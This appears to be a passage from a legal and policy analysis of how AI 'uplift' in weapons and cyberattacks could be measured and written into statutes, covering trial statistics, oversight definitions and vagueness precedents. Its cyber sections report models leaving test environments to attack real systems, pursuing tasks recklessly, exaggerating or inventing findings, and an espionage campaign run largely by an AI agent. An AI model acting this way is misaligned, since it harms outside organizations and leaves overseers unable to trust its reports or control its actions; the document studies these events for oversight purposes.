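The rule does not specify how to combine the domains. Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon," which suggests that one domain is enough, but Gupta and colleagues summarize their result as below the threshold overall. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) likewise reports a Nemesys study that found "meaningful" radiological uplift but placed the model below the overall CBRN threshold. That study had nearly 800 participants, and the paper may be an earlier account of the same work. Amazon added safeguards anyway. Under a statute, the choice between these readings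 could determine whether a company had broken the law.

### False alarms and misses

Each condition in the rule prevents some false alarms but also causes some misses. We can estimate the size of this trade-off for the chemical domain, where each plan gets 29 scores from rating five stages on every measure and adding the overall estimates. Suppose the model truly raises one of those scores by one point, both for people starting from scratch and for those revising. Suppose also that the scores, and each person's changes between the two days, have a standard deviation of two points.

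| Rule | Chance of a false alarm if the model has no effect | Chance of detecting the one-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Generative uplift significant at 5% | 52% | 78% |
| Also at least 10% of the range | 8% | 50% |
| Also significant after correction for 29 comparisons | 2.5% | 35% |
| Also the same for revisionist uplift (Amazon's rule) | Under 0.1% | 20% |
| Either form enough, with the size condition and correction | 4% | 65% |

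These figures are illustrative. They treat the 29 scores as independent, which exaggerates the false alarms in the first row, and a model that raised several scores at once would be easier to detect. The overall pattern doesn't depend on these details. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, a false alarm is about as likely as not. Applying every condition almost eliminates false alarms, but the rule then misses four out of five gains of the size it defines as material.

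A larger trial would only partly solve this. When the true gain exactly equals the minimum, the measured gain will fall below the minimum by chance half the time, however many people take part. On the same assumptions, Amazon's rule would detect a two-point gain about 99 percent of the time, so it works well as a test for large effects. A regulator who wanted to detect one-point gains reliably would have to set the minimum below one point.

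The 10-point minimum is also badly suited to rare events. A model that raised the chance of mass casualties from 2 to 11 percent would increase it more than fivefold and still fall short of the minimum. In the biological domain, technical experts gave the model-assisted plans an average 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties, so the difference on this measure could not have reached 10 points even if the plans written without the model had no chance.

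### Whether either form of uplift should be enough

A real attacker needs only one way to benefit. If a chatbot helps someone who uses it from the start, it helps them no less because it is poor at revising other people's drafts. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant changes in opposite directions for the two forms of uplift. A rule that requires both forms will ignore such a gain.

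The reason to require both generative and revisionist uplift is that nobody in the study revised a plan without the model. The crossover group's improvement therefore includes whatever people would have gained from four more hours and a second look, and a rule that accepted revisionist uplift alone would attribute some of that gain to the model. The generative comparison doesn't have this problem, because both groups had a single six-hour session. The better solution is to add a group that revises with a search engine, and then accept either form of uplift.

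The chemical verdict is the most likely to change under such a rule, because its operational scores showed revisionist uplift close to the threshold. The overall finding would still have been the same, since the estimated chance of delivery was 11 percent and the reliability criterion required 55 percent.

### The cut-offs

Gupta and colleagues chose the 10 percent and 70 percent cut-offs after discussion with their experts. The cut-offs are judgments, since the danger is not materially different when a model gives expert-level instruction in 11 percent of cases rather than 9. Even a rate of 5 percent, below the lower cut-off, would mean expert-level help for 50,000 people if a million used the model. The choice did not affect the overall verdict in this study, because the radiological result cleared both cut-offs easily and the other domains failed for other reasons.

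The instruction criterion is especially easy to meet. A conversation meets it if a response contains an instructional keyword, such as "steps," and a scientific one, such as "gram," so even a bread recipe could pass. In every domain, between 96 and 98 percent of the plans met the criterion, so it did little to distinguish one plan from another.

The reliability thresholds look more objective because they come from records of past attacks. Of 387 chemical plots in one database, 214 led to the use of an agent, which gives the 55 percent threshold for delivery. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots did, which gives 7 percent. The method therefore sets the lowest threshold for the type of attack that has failed most often. Radiological plans passed with an estimated reliability of 23 percent, but would have failed against the chemical threshold. This is partly reasonable, because a plan that beats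 a poor historical record may be a real change. But the criterion compares an expert's guess about a written plan with the outcomes of actual plots, and it doesn't subtract what people achieved without the model.

The choice of experts also matters. Technical experts gave the biological plans a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties, while operational experts gave them almost 20 percent. Gupta and colleagues use the lower figure, which makes a finding of uplift less likely. The average of the two, about 11 percent, would have exceeded the 4 percent threshold for mass casualties, but the plans would still have failed on delivery.

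Small drafting errors can have large effects in a rule this detailed. A note beneath the paper's main results gives the reliability threshold as 70 percent, apparently through confusion with the instruction criterion. Had that threshold applied, no domain would have met it, and the radiological finding would have disappeared.

### The retest

A strict rule makes a retest easy to pass. On the assumptions above, a model that still gave a one-point gain would pass four times out of five. The radiological domain was retested because its first scores were high, and scores that are high partly by luck tend to fall the second time even if nothing has changed. Gupta and colleagues do not report the retest's sample size or scores, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new safeguards. A developer should have to pass an equivalence test to show that a fix worked.

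This suggests using different rules for different consequences. A sensitive rule that accepts either form of uplift would suit a duty to add filters or run a larger trial, since a false alarm would burden the developer little. A rule requiring the full set of conditions would suit a fine or an order to withdraw a model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says its members' shared biological threshold should mainly inform decisions about further assessment and safeguards.

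### Plans that nobody carried out

All of these scores are for written work. No participant obtained a material or built anything, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' estimates are projections. They consider this unavoidable because no ethical study could let people carry out the attacks.

Experts can be badly wrong about such projections. The virologists who forecast Active Site's results greatly overestimated how many novices would finish. If experts overrate all plans equally, the error largely cancels out when a researcher subtracts one group's scores from the other's, but not in the reliability criterion, which uses the estimates directly. Uplift scores can also mislead because a chatbot may improve how a plan is written without making it more likely to work. Experts can be impressed by fluent, complete-looking text even when they do not know the plan's source.

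### Whom to test

Gupta and colleagues defined a non-expert more precisely than any company policy does. Participants in the chemical domain needed at least one college-level chemistry course and could not have finished a chemistry degree, though they could be studying for one. The biological and radiological rules were similar, and courses such as anatomy or nutrition did not count toward biology. The nuclear domain required no coursework, because ordinary courses teach little about smuggling, and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science.

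Amazon's study left out people with no training, on the assumption that they could not turn a model's instructions into action and would face too many other obstacles. That assumption concerns what an uplift study is meant to measure. In Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study, people with degrees in subjects such as English and film became several times as accurate on biology problems when they had AI. They may still fail at laboratory work, but a trial could test that.

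Amazon's CBRN study excluded trained people partly to avoid mistaking their existing abilities for help from the model, which would exaggerate the uplift. This reason is weak. If the groups with and without the model both contain experts, the experts' existing ability raises both groups' scores and cancels out in the comparison. Including experts could even shrink the measured effect, because people who already score well have less room to improve. The better reason is that most company policies are about whether a model creates new attackers, and experts were already capable of attacks.

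Critics of novice studies reply that uplift to experts comes first and matters more. Experts know what to ask and notice wrong answers, so a model can help them long before it can guide a beginner through a whole procedure. A regulator who waited for a positive novice trial would learn of the danger late. Past attackers were also often trained. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. The FBI concluded that an Army biodefense researcher had mailed the anthrax letters of 2001.

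Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives this argument some support. Testers found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their own work. In a separate exercise, five teams with access to the model spent 16 hours designing a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of general microbiologists from that of plant disease specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. This suggests that scientists working just outside their own field may gain a great deal from the model, although the exercise did not measure the gain because every team had access.

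The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to commit mass murder, in a country with 300 million people without advanced training and 200,000 biology PhDs. That gives 300 dangerous novices and an expected 0.2 dangerous experts, so a model would have to add 1,500 times as much to an expert's chance of success as to a novice's to create the same number of extra attacks. That is possible. If a model raised a novice's chance from one in a million to two in a million, and an expert's from 1 to 2 percent, experts would account for almost seven times as many extra attacks as novices. If it raised the novice's chance to 1 in 1,000 instead, novices would account for about 150 times as many as experts. Which group matters more depends on success rates that nobody knows, and it can change as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found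 that newer models give more accurate laboratory advice, which should be most helpful to people who cannot spot mistakes.

### Which population a statute should name

Company labels are not a safe basis for a law because companies define them differently. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic relevant technical background and is close to what Microsoft calls a "medium-skilled" actor. A new chemistry graduate falls within Anthropic's CB-1 threshold but would have been too qualified for Amazon's study. Amazon's own framework uses a different population for cyberattacks, "moderately skilled" people with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

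A statute should define two populations by their education and experience, and pair each with a type of harm. For known weapons, the population could be people with some relevant coursework but no professional experience, because they are numerous and researchers can recruit them. For new or more dangerous weapons, it could be trained scientists working outside their specialty. Microsoft's policy, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, already does roughly this, with separate criteria for experts and less skilled people, and for known and novel threats. Uplift in either population should be enough to meet the legal threshold, after a statistical correction for the extra comparisons.

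Trials with scientists are harder to run because scientists' experience varies widely, from recent graduates to professors with 20 years in the field. Researchers could ask each scientist to complete two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, and vary which comes first, so that each person serves as their own control. Amazon's crossover group did not allow this comparison, because everyone worked without the model first and then returned to the same plan with it.

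### Thresholds based on what a tool can do

RAND's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee et al., 2026) proposes thresholds that don't require choosing a population. Its "if-then" framework links specific hazardous capabilities to risk thresholds and policy responses, so that officials can prepare before a tool reaches a threshold. The report argues that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular technical advances, and that current oversight cannot respond to new capabilities in near real time.

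A hypothetical rule of this kind might require a developer to check who its users are if its program can design a complete viral genome that works in laboratory tests. Specialists could test the program directly, without recruiting hundreds of people or arguing about a control group. But a program can have this capability without providing uplift, because older free software might do the same thing or only a handful of people might be able to use the output. Whoever writes the list of capabilities has to make those judgments in advance, so the baseline and the actor population still influence the threshold, but less visibly.

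That is a reasonable trade-off for biological design tools. Their users are mostly trained scientists, who are hard to recruit in large numbers, and their output is a sequence that a laboratory can check. It suits chatbots less well, because their value depends on what a person does with the conversation. Amazon's model would have crossed a capability threshold set at expert-level instruction in all four domains, including the three where the trial did not find material uplift. For a chatbot, a capability test is more useful as an inexpensive way to decide when to run a human trial.

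## AI-run cyberattacks: uplift when the model does the work

In the biology trials, people had to do the physical work, so researchers could compare those who had a model with those who did not. Because a cyberattack happens on computers, an AI agent (a model with software that lets it run programs and act on the results) can do most of the work. The attacker may only pick a target and approve a few decisions. Measuring uplift then means asking what the attacker could have done instead with ordinary hacking software, hired specialists or another company's model.

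Uplift depends on what the attacker could have done without the agent. Suppose an attacker has $50,000. Specialists charge $5,000 per target and break into one in ten, while an agent costs $200 per target and succeeds equally often. The attacker can expect one intrusion with the specialists and 25 with the agent. A trial that compared success rates per target would show no uplift, because the agent changes only the number of attempts. A teenager with no money and no criminal contacts can't hire specialists, so the baseline is free software, and the agent may raise the chance of success from almost nothing.

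If a model's uplift is measured against other available models, it may last only a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent downloadable models did about as well on cyber tests as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Researchers have begun to separate the danger of a person attacking with AI's help from that of an agent carrying out a whole attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls the first "uplift" and the second "autonomy". *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) defines "help" as what the agent achieves alone, not as any improvement in human performance.

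### The human trials

There are few human trials of cyber uplift. The largest randomized one is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), which RAND carried out for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking exercises. Half could use leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

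Most of the trial's estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising given its size. If 20 percent of novices could finish without AI, a trial would need about 96 novices per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an 18-percentage-point gain. This trial had fewer than 80 people per group, and some of them were not novices.

Novices who finished an exercise did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed to finish. If AI helps slower people finish, including their times will make the average time saving look smaller than it is. Half of the AI users had a model refuse a request, so the trial tested models with safeguards in place, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial used models with their biology filters removed.

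A smaller trial found a much clearer effect. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorized attack on a network to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to use a coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model. The other member could not use any language model. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical practice network.

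Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached the network's internal systems, compared with three of the 20 without it. The uplift ratio is 4.3 and the uplift difference is 50 percentage points, with a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 76 if we ignore the pairing. AI users also averaged 15.3 confirmed security findings, against 5.6 for those without AI, but someone working without AI got the highest individual score.

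Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once with nobody directing it. It scored 76, above the AI users' average of 66, but did not reach an internal system. This suggests that people still contributed something the agent lacked, but one run is thin evidence. An agent with the AI-assisted group's 65 percent chance of reaching an internal system would fail about a third of the time.

Other studies are less informative about uplift. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reported on a contest that compared 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained most, the opposite of the RAND trial, but the teams that used AI may have differed from the human-only teams in other ways. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 contestants who used an AI assistant and compared people with autonomous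 agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) relied mainly on one novice, who was also the researcher.

Company tests mostly measure the model alone, so they don't fill the gap. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such tests as benchmarks for finding new software flaws and as "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information.

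### From chatbots to agents

RAND published its trial on May 28, 2026, and four weeks later published a retest that made the results obsolete. In the retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April. It solved each exercise in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no real cyber expertise and intervened only when a process got stuck.

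Both the models and the way people used them had changed since the trial, so the retest can't show how much each contributed. But repeating the trial with this agent would mostly test whether novices could install it, because who the attackers are matters less once the agent supplies the skill.

When an AI agent carries out the attack, the attacker's budget matters more than their technical skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that giving agents ten times as much computing improved their performance by up to 59 percent, with no particular technical skill needed from the operator. A threshold for autonomous attacks should therefore specify the computing budget for testing, because otherwise a developer could pass by stopping the test early.

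Practice systems usually contain a planted weakness, which makes them easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) instead used a simulated company network that had undergone a security review and contained no planted route in. Both models solved it with their safeguards off. Although the network was still a simulation, this result is much better evidence about real attacks than a high score on puzzles.

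### The espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes attacks on about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work without human help, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

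Anthropic based this estimate on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. It did not define a unit of work, so the percentage is hard to interpret. If one counts operations, even an ordinary program that checks 10,000 addresses does nearly all the work. The human share would be larger if one counted important decisions instead.

The share of work a model does also doesn't measure uplift. A model could do 90 percent of a job its users could have done themselves, or only 5 percent that includes the one step they couldn't do. The group was well resourced and mostly used publicly available hacking tools, so it might have broken into the same organizations by assigning more people. The more likely benefit was scale. In one of Anthropic's examples, one to four hours of work by Claude needed two to ten minutes of human attention. Someone who spent ten minutes on each four-hour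 task could in principle supervise 24 at once.

Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially mount similar attacks. The campaign could not show this, because professionals ran it. Later cases are better evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organizations and gained internal access to at least 14. Anthropic judged that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That judgment is informed, but nobody measured what the activist could have done without AI.

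### The test incidents

Between July and September 2026, AI companies and AISI disclosed that models had entered or attacked real systems during security tests. OpenAI reported on July 21 that its models had left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic then searched its records and reported four incidents. AISI reported another on August 4. In that incident, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A Meta model also hacked a real company during a test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

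In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time without human input. In one incident, a model obtained several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model's actions affected 15 outside systems. The first three incidents involved only basic techniques, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

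Uplift describes these events poorly, because nobody was trying to attack the organizations. The attacks depended on the models' willingness to attack as well as their ability. Anthropic found that the models had ignored or misread evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models were not less capable, so a threshold based only on capability would miss the improvement.

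### What a court could check

A court examining an attack would probably start with the AI company's logs, which can show a good deal about what the model did but much less about what would have happened without it.

| Measure | What logs can show | What logs can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | How long the agent worked and how often a person gave instructions | How long the attacker would have taken without it |
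| Cost per successful intrusion | How much computing the attacker used | The attacker's other costs, and whether each intrusion really worked |
| Skill level needed | What the attacker asked for | What the attacker already knew |
| Number of targets reached | Which systems the agent contacted | Attacks the same person made with other tools |

The number of targets is the easiest to check, because investigators can compare the AI company's logs with the victims' records. It still needs a baseline, since ordinary software can also contact thousands of systems. Cost has a more practical baseline than the others, because specialists charge for similar work and a court could hear evidence about their prices. Skill is the hardest to prove, because an expert may ask simple questions to save time and a novice may copy a sophisticated request from someone else.

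Logs can also be wrong or incomplete. In the espionage campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so its report of a successful intrusion would not prove that one had happened. The activist in the 2026 report used stolen account keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. noze reports that 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined after the Hugging Face incident were spoofed. A company can see only how its own model is used, and someone who runs a downloaded model on private hardware may leave no company logs.

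A model's written reasoning is even weaker evidence. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly continued its attack. A court should therefore give more weight to what a model did than to its stated reasons.

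### Human oversight as a legal line

SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while the FRONTIER Act also covers a model's help with cyber weapons if that help is not publicly available. The same attack can therefore fall under one but not the other. Each attack in the table is assumed to cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident, so that coverage depends only on the model's role.

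| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| A person directs every step, and the model builds an attack program that the person could not get elsewhere | Not covered | Covered |
| A person directs every step, using stolen passwords and public tools, and the model speeds up the work | Not covered | Probably not covered, unless the tools count as a cyber weapon |
| The model does most of the work, and a person briefly approves key steps | Depends on "meaningful" | Depends on "meaningful," but may be covered as help with a cyber weapon |
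| The model attacks by itself after a person names a target | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| The model attacks a real company by mistake during an unattended test | Covered | Covered |

The espionage campaign resembles the third row, although nothing in Anthropic's account suggests damage on that scale. Neither law settles whether people's involvement in the campaign was meaningful. A developer would argue that people approved the important steps and could have stopped the attack. A regulator would reply that ten minutes of review after four hours of work is not meaningful.

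Yu and colleagues' trial suggests that frequent human involvement does not ensure human control. The 20 AI users intervened 1,131 times, or about seven times an hour each. Even so, 15 of them went beyond the systems they had permission to test, compared with two of the 20 people without AI. A useful definition of control would require that a person understood what the model was about to do, had time to refuse, and could stop it.

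The autonomy requirement has a reasonable purpose. When a person directs an attack, the criminal law can already punish that person, and the developer may have supplied only a general coding tool. But an attack's autonomy is a poor measure of its harm. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions in its September report. Under SB 53, adding a human approval step could take an attack outside the definition without reducing the harm to its victims.

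A better law would apply the same damage threshold to assisted and autonomous attacks, and use the degree of human control to decide who is responsible. Some US senators want both developers and users to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A claim for harm would still require proof that the model contributed to it.

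The test incidents caused far too little damage to meet either law's threshold. A reporting duty can cover such events if it does not require uplift or a billion-dollar loss. The summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists "loss of control" as a separate kind of critical safety incident. It is debatable whether that phrase fits a model that was pursuing its assigned task against the wrong target.

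### More flaws and better defenses

Counting the software flaws AI can find would greatly overstate the harm if attackers exploit only a small share of them. Suppose AI doubles the number of flaws found in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers exploit 1 percent of them both before and after. Attackers would exploit only 500 of the 50,000 additional flaws.

A constant share would be only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws would still double, from 500 to 1,000. That number would rise less if attackers lacked time to use the extra flaws or if defenders repaired them first. It also does not measure damage, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

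Defenders use the same capability to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyze data from the espionage campaign. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the British government's tests of frontier models for its own cyber defense. Sperisen and colleagues warn that testing only attacks leaves out the gains to defenders, and they recommend adding defenders to the tests who can detect and counter the agent. Testers also have to check that repairs last, because a fix that stops one attack may not stop the next.

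The baseline depends on whether defenders also have AI. Suppose that attackers succeed 10 percent of the time when nobody has AI, 12 percent when both sides have it, and 4 percent when only defenders do. Once defenders have AI, an attacker's access to it adds 8 points, but attacks are only 2 points more likely to succeed than before anyone had AI. The 8-point figure is relevant to whether a company should block a suspected attacker, and the 2-point figure to whether it should release the model to everyone. Right after a release, before defenders have repaired the flaws the model can find, the increase could be much larger than 2 points, which is a good reason to give defenders access first.

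## Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project: whether the wording is too vague

A company that California penalizes for misjudging "meaningful" oversight, "expert-level" help or a "material" contribution could dispute the facts, but it could also argue that these words are unconstitutionally vague. Under the vagueness doctrine, which US courts base on the guarantee of due process of law, a law is invalid if it does not give people fair notice of what it forbids or requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily.

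Neither test requires a law to be precise. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on noise that disturbed classes at a nearby school. The ban set no decibel limit, but the justices thought people could judge a noise by whether it disrupted normal school activity. They also warned that unclear laws lead people to avoid lawful speech to be safe.

How much clarity a law needs depends on what it regulates. *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) concerned a town that required shops to have a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court upheld the rule, explaining that economic regulation gets a lenient test because businesses can study the law in advance and ask officials what it means. Criminal laws need more clarity because the consequences of a mistake are worse, and laws that may inhibit speech face the strictest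 test.

An agency can create a vagueness problem by applying a stricter policy to past conduct. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's sanctions against broadcasters for brief swearing and nudity because the agency had tightened its policy only after the programs aired. An uplift regulator would make the same mistake if it adopted a stricter baseline in March and penalized a company under it for a model released in January.

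SB 53 imposes civil penalties on large companies, which favors the lenient test. But it also requires those companies to publish statements about risk, and its definition depends partly on the information a model gives people, so a developer would ask for the strict test. Under the FRONTIER Act, only willfully disobeying an order could lead to prison. Since the order would specify what the company must stop, fair notice is a smaller problem there than the Secretary's freedom to decide who receives an order.

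### The terrorism case

The closest Supreme Court precedent on the word "expert" is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a foreign terrorist organization, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, or life if someone dies. The statute lists what counts as support, including money, weapons, lodging and training. Congress added "expert advice or assistance" to the list in 2001.

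The challengers included a human rights group, the Humanitarian Law Project, and its president, a retired administrative law judge. They wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to resolve disputes peacefully through international law and how to petition the United Nations. The government had designated the PKK a terrorist organization, and the challengers sued in 1998 because they feared prosecution.

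After lower courts repeatedly found parts of the statute too vague, Congress added definitions in 2004. It defined "expert advice or assistance" as advice or assistance "derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge," and "training" as teaching a "specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge." The challengers replied that "specific," "general" and "specialized" are matters of degree, which left it unclear whether a geography course, for example, would count as training. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, again found several of the terms vague, partly because they could cover protected speech.

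The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the appeals court had confused vagueness with a free-speech objection, since a term can cover protected speech and still be clear. The challengers' plans also fell plainly within the definitions, and the challengers had described them as "training" and "expert advice." They could not rely on the difficulty of classifying geography lessons, because they did not propose to teach geography. The Court added that, unlike "annoying" and "indecent," these terms do not call for purely subjective judgments, and that the law's knowledge requirement reduced any remaining vagueness. It upheld the law only as applied to these plans and left harder cases open. Three justices dissented on free-speech grounds but agreed that the statute was clear enough.

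### "Expert advice" and "expert-level assistance"

A state defending SB 53 would cite *Holder*, but the two laws have less in common than their wording suggests.

| | Material-support statute | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Help | "Expert advice or assistance," defined by the kind of knowledge it comes from | "Expert-level assistance," undefined |
| Who receives it | A terrorist organization | Anyone making or releasing a covered weapon |
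| "Material" | Part of the name for a list of prohibited support | Describes how much the model must contribute to mass harm |
| What the defendant must know or foresee | That the group is designated or engages in terrorism | A "foreseeable" risk |
| Exclusion | Medicine and religious materials; "training" also leaves out general knowledge | Information publicly accessible in substantially similar form |

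The federal statute defines "expert advice" by the source of the knowledge, while "expert-level" in SB 53 refers to the quality of the advice. If California copied the federal definition, it would cover nearly every correct answer about chemistry, because those answers derive from scientific knowledge. The definition works in the terrorism statute because the statute also restricts who receives the advice. For example, a lecturer may explain UN petitions to students but not to the PKK. A similar restriction would be hard to apply to a chatbot because its developer usually does not know who is asking.

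*Holder* gives even less support to "materially contribute." A prosecutor need not show that the defendant's help made an attack more likely, because Congress found that "any contribution" to terrorist groups facilitates their crimes. The Court therefore never had to compare the group's abilities with and without the help. SB 53, by contrast, makes the size of the contribution part of the definition.

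*Holder* helps the state in clear cases. A developer whose model guided a user through every stage of making a nerve agent could not win a vagueness challenge by pointing to harder cases. The precedent is less useful to the state when a model has summarized fifty papers or diagnosed one failed experiment.

### Judging an imagined case

Five years later, in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a criminal provision that made judges estimate risk. The provision was part of a law that imposed at least 15 years in prison on people caught with a gun after three "violent" felonies. It defined these to include any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another." Under earlier decisions, judges had to ignore what the defendant had done and picture the "ordinary case" of the crime. The question in *Johnson* was whether illegally possessing a short-barreled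 shotgun counted as a violent felony.

Judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk of an imagined crime and did not know how much risk was enough, and the majority found these two uncertainties intolerable together. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, some justices had pictured the homeowner chasing the burglar and a violent encounter, while others had pictured the homeowner shouting from a window and the burglar running away. The Court had once relied on a statistical report about people who fail to turn up for prison, but most crimes have no such report, and the available studies may be flawed or may disagree.

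*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended this reasoning to immigration. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident with two California burglary convictions, under a clause covering crimes with a "substantial risk" of physical force. Justice Elena Kagan found that this clause also combined an imagined ordinary case with an ill-defined level of risk. The government asked for a looser test because deportation is a civil matter, but four justices refused, SCOTUSblog reported. Neil Gorsuch cast the fifth vote to strike down the clause. According to Courthouse News, he noted that California's burglary law covers both armed intruders and door-to-door salesmen with shady products, so no one could identify its ordinary case.

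A statute covering any model that "would materially help a typical novice" make a biological weapon would be vague in two ways. An official would have to imagine both the novice, who might be a biology undergraduate or an English graduate, and the novice's attack. The official would then have to decide how much help is material.

The reply is that an uplift standard applies to an actual model. The Supreme Court wrote in *Johnson* that it did not generally doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct." Rory Little, writing for SCOTUSblog, asked whether the real problem was the rule that made judges ignore the facts. If so, an uplift standard is safe as long as the official looks at the particular model. A developer can also test its model before release, while Johnson had no way to test the risk of ordinary shotgun possession.

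This reply is only partly right, because the statute does not specify which people a trial must recruit or what they must achieve. Replacing the imagined novice with real people is a large improvement, but the same data from Active Site's trial met some plausible rules and failed others. An uplift standard tied to a described test would therefore probably survive a vagueness challenge under *Johnson*, while the bare phrase about a typical novice is vulnerable. A standard that applies after an attack is safer still, because it concerns a real attacker and answers the model actually gave, although someone must reconstruct what would have happened without the model.

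### What courts might make of "material"

A March 2026 ruling is more worrying for California because it concerned a civil law that used nearly the same word. The state's children's privacy law barred online businesses from using a child's data in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel that this wording was probably too vague, and the panel kept a temporary block on it. The maximum penalty was $7,500 per child, far below SB 53's $1 million per violation.

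California had offered clear examples, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. Smith called these extreme and asked about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. The phrase "reason to know" did not make the law clearer, because a company cannot know that it is causing material detriment if nobody can tell what that is. The state also argued that the law's phrase "best interests of children" had a settled meaning in custody cases. The panel answered that family courts apply it to one child with a full factual record, while a company would have to predict what was best for all the children who might use its product.

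That last point applies to "materially contribute." A jury can decide whether conduct was a substantial factor in one injury after weeks of evidence. SB 53 makes a developer apply a similar idea in advance to everyone who might use its model. But SB 53 defines the harm much more clearly, with numerical thresholds, so companies don't have to guess whether minor harms count.

The objection to qualitative uplift standards is therefore that two careful people can disagree about what to measure, starting with the baseline. An attorney general could choose a baseline that made a company's model look dangerous or one that cleared it, depending on how they felt about the company. Close cases are not the objection, since clear laws also produce them. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court treated "pervasive disagreement about the nature of the inquiry" as more telling than disagreement about results.

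Defenders of these standards can reply that much of the law requires people to meet standards that have no numerical threshold. Drivers and surgeons, for example, must use reasonable care. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal antitrust law because people's fates often depend on judging a matter of degree correctly. The companies covered by SB 53's main duties also employ specialists in these risks and use similar words in their own policies. A developer that promises safeguards for models that "significantly help" people make weapons would struggle to argue that no one understands what a "material" contribution is.

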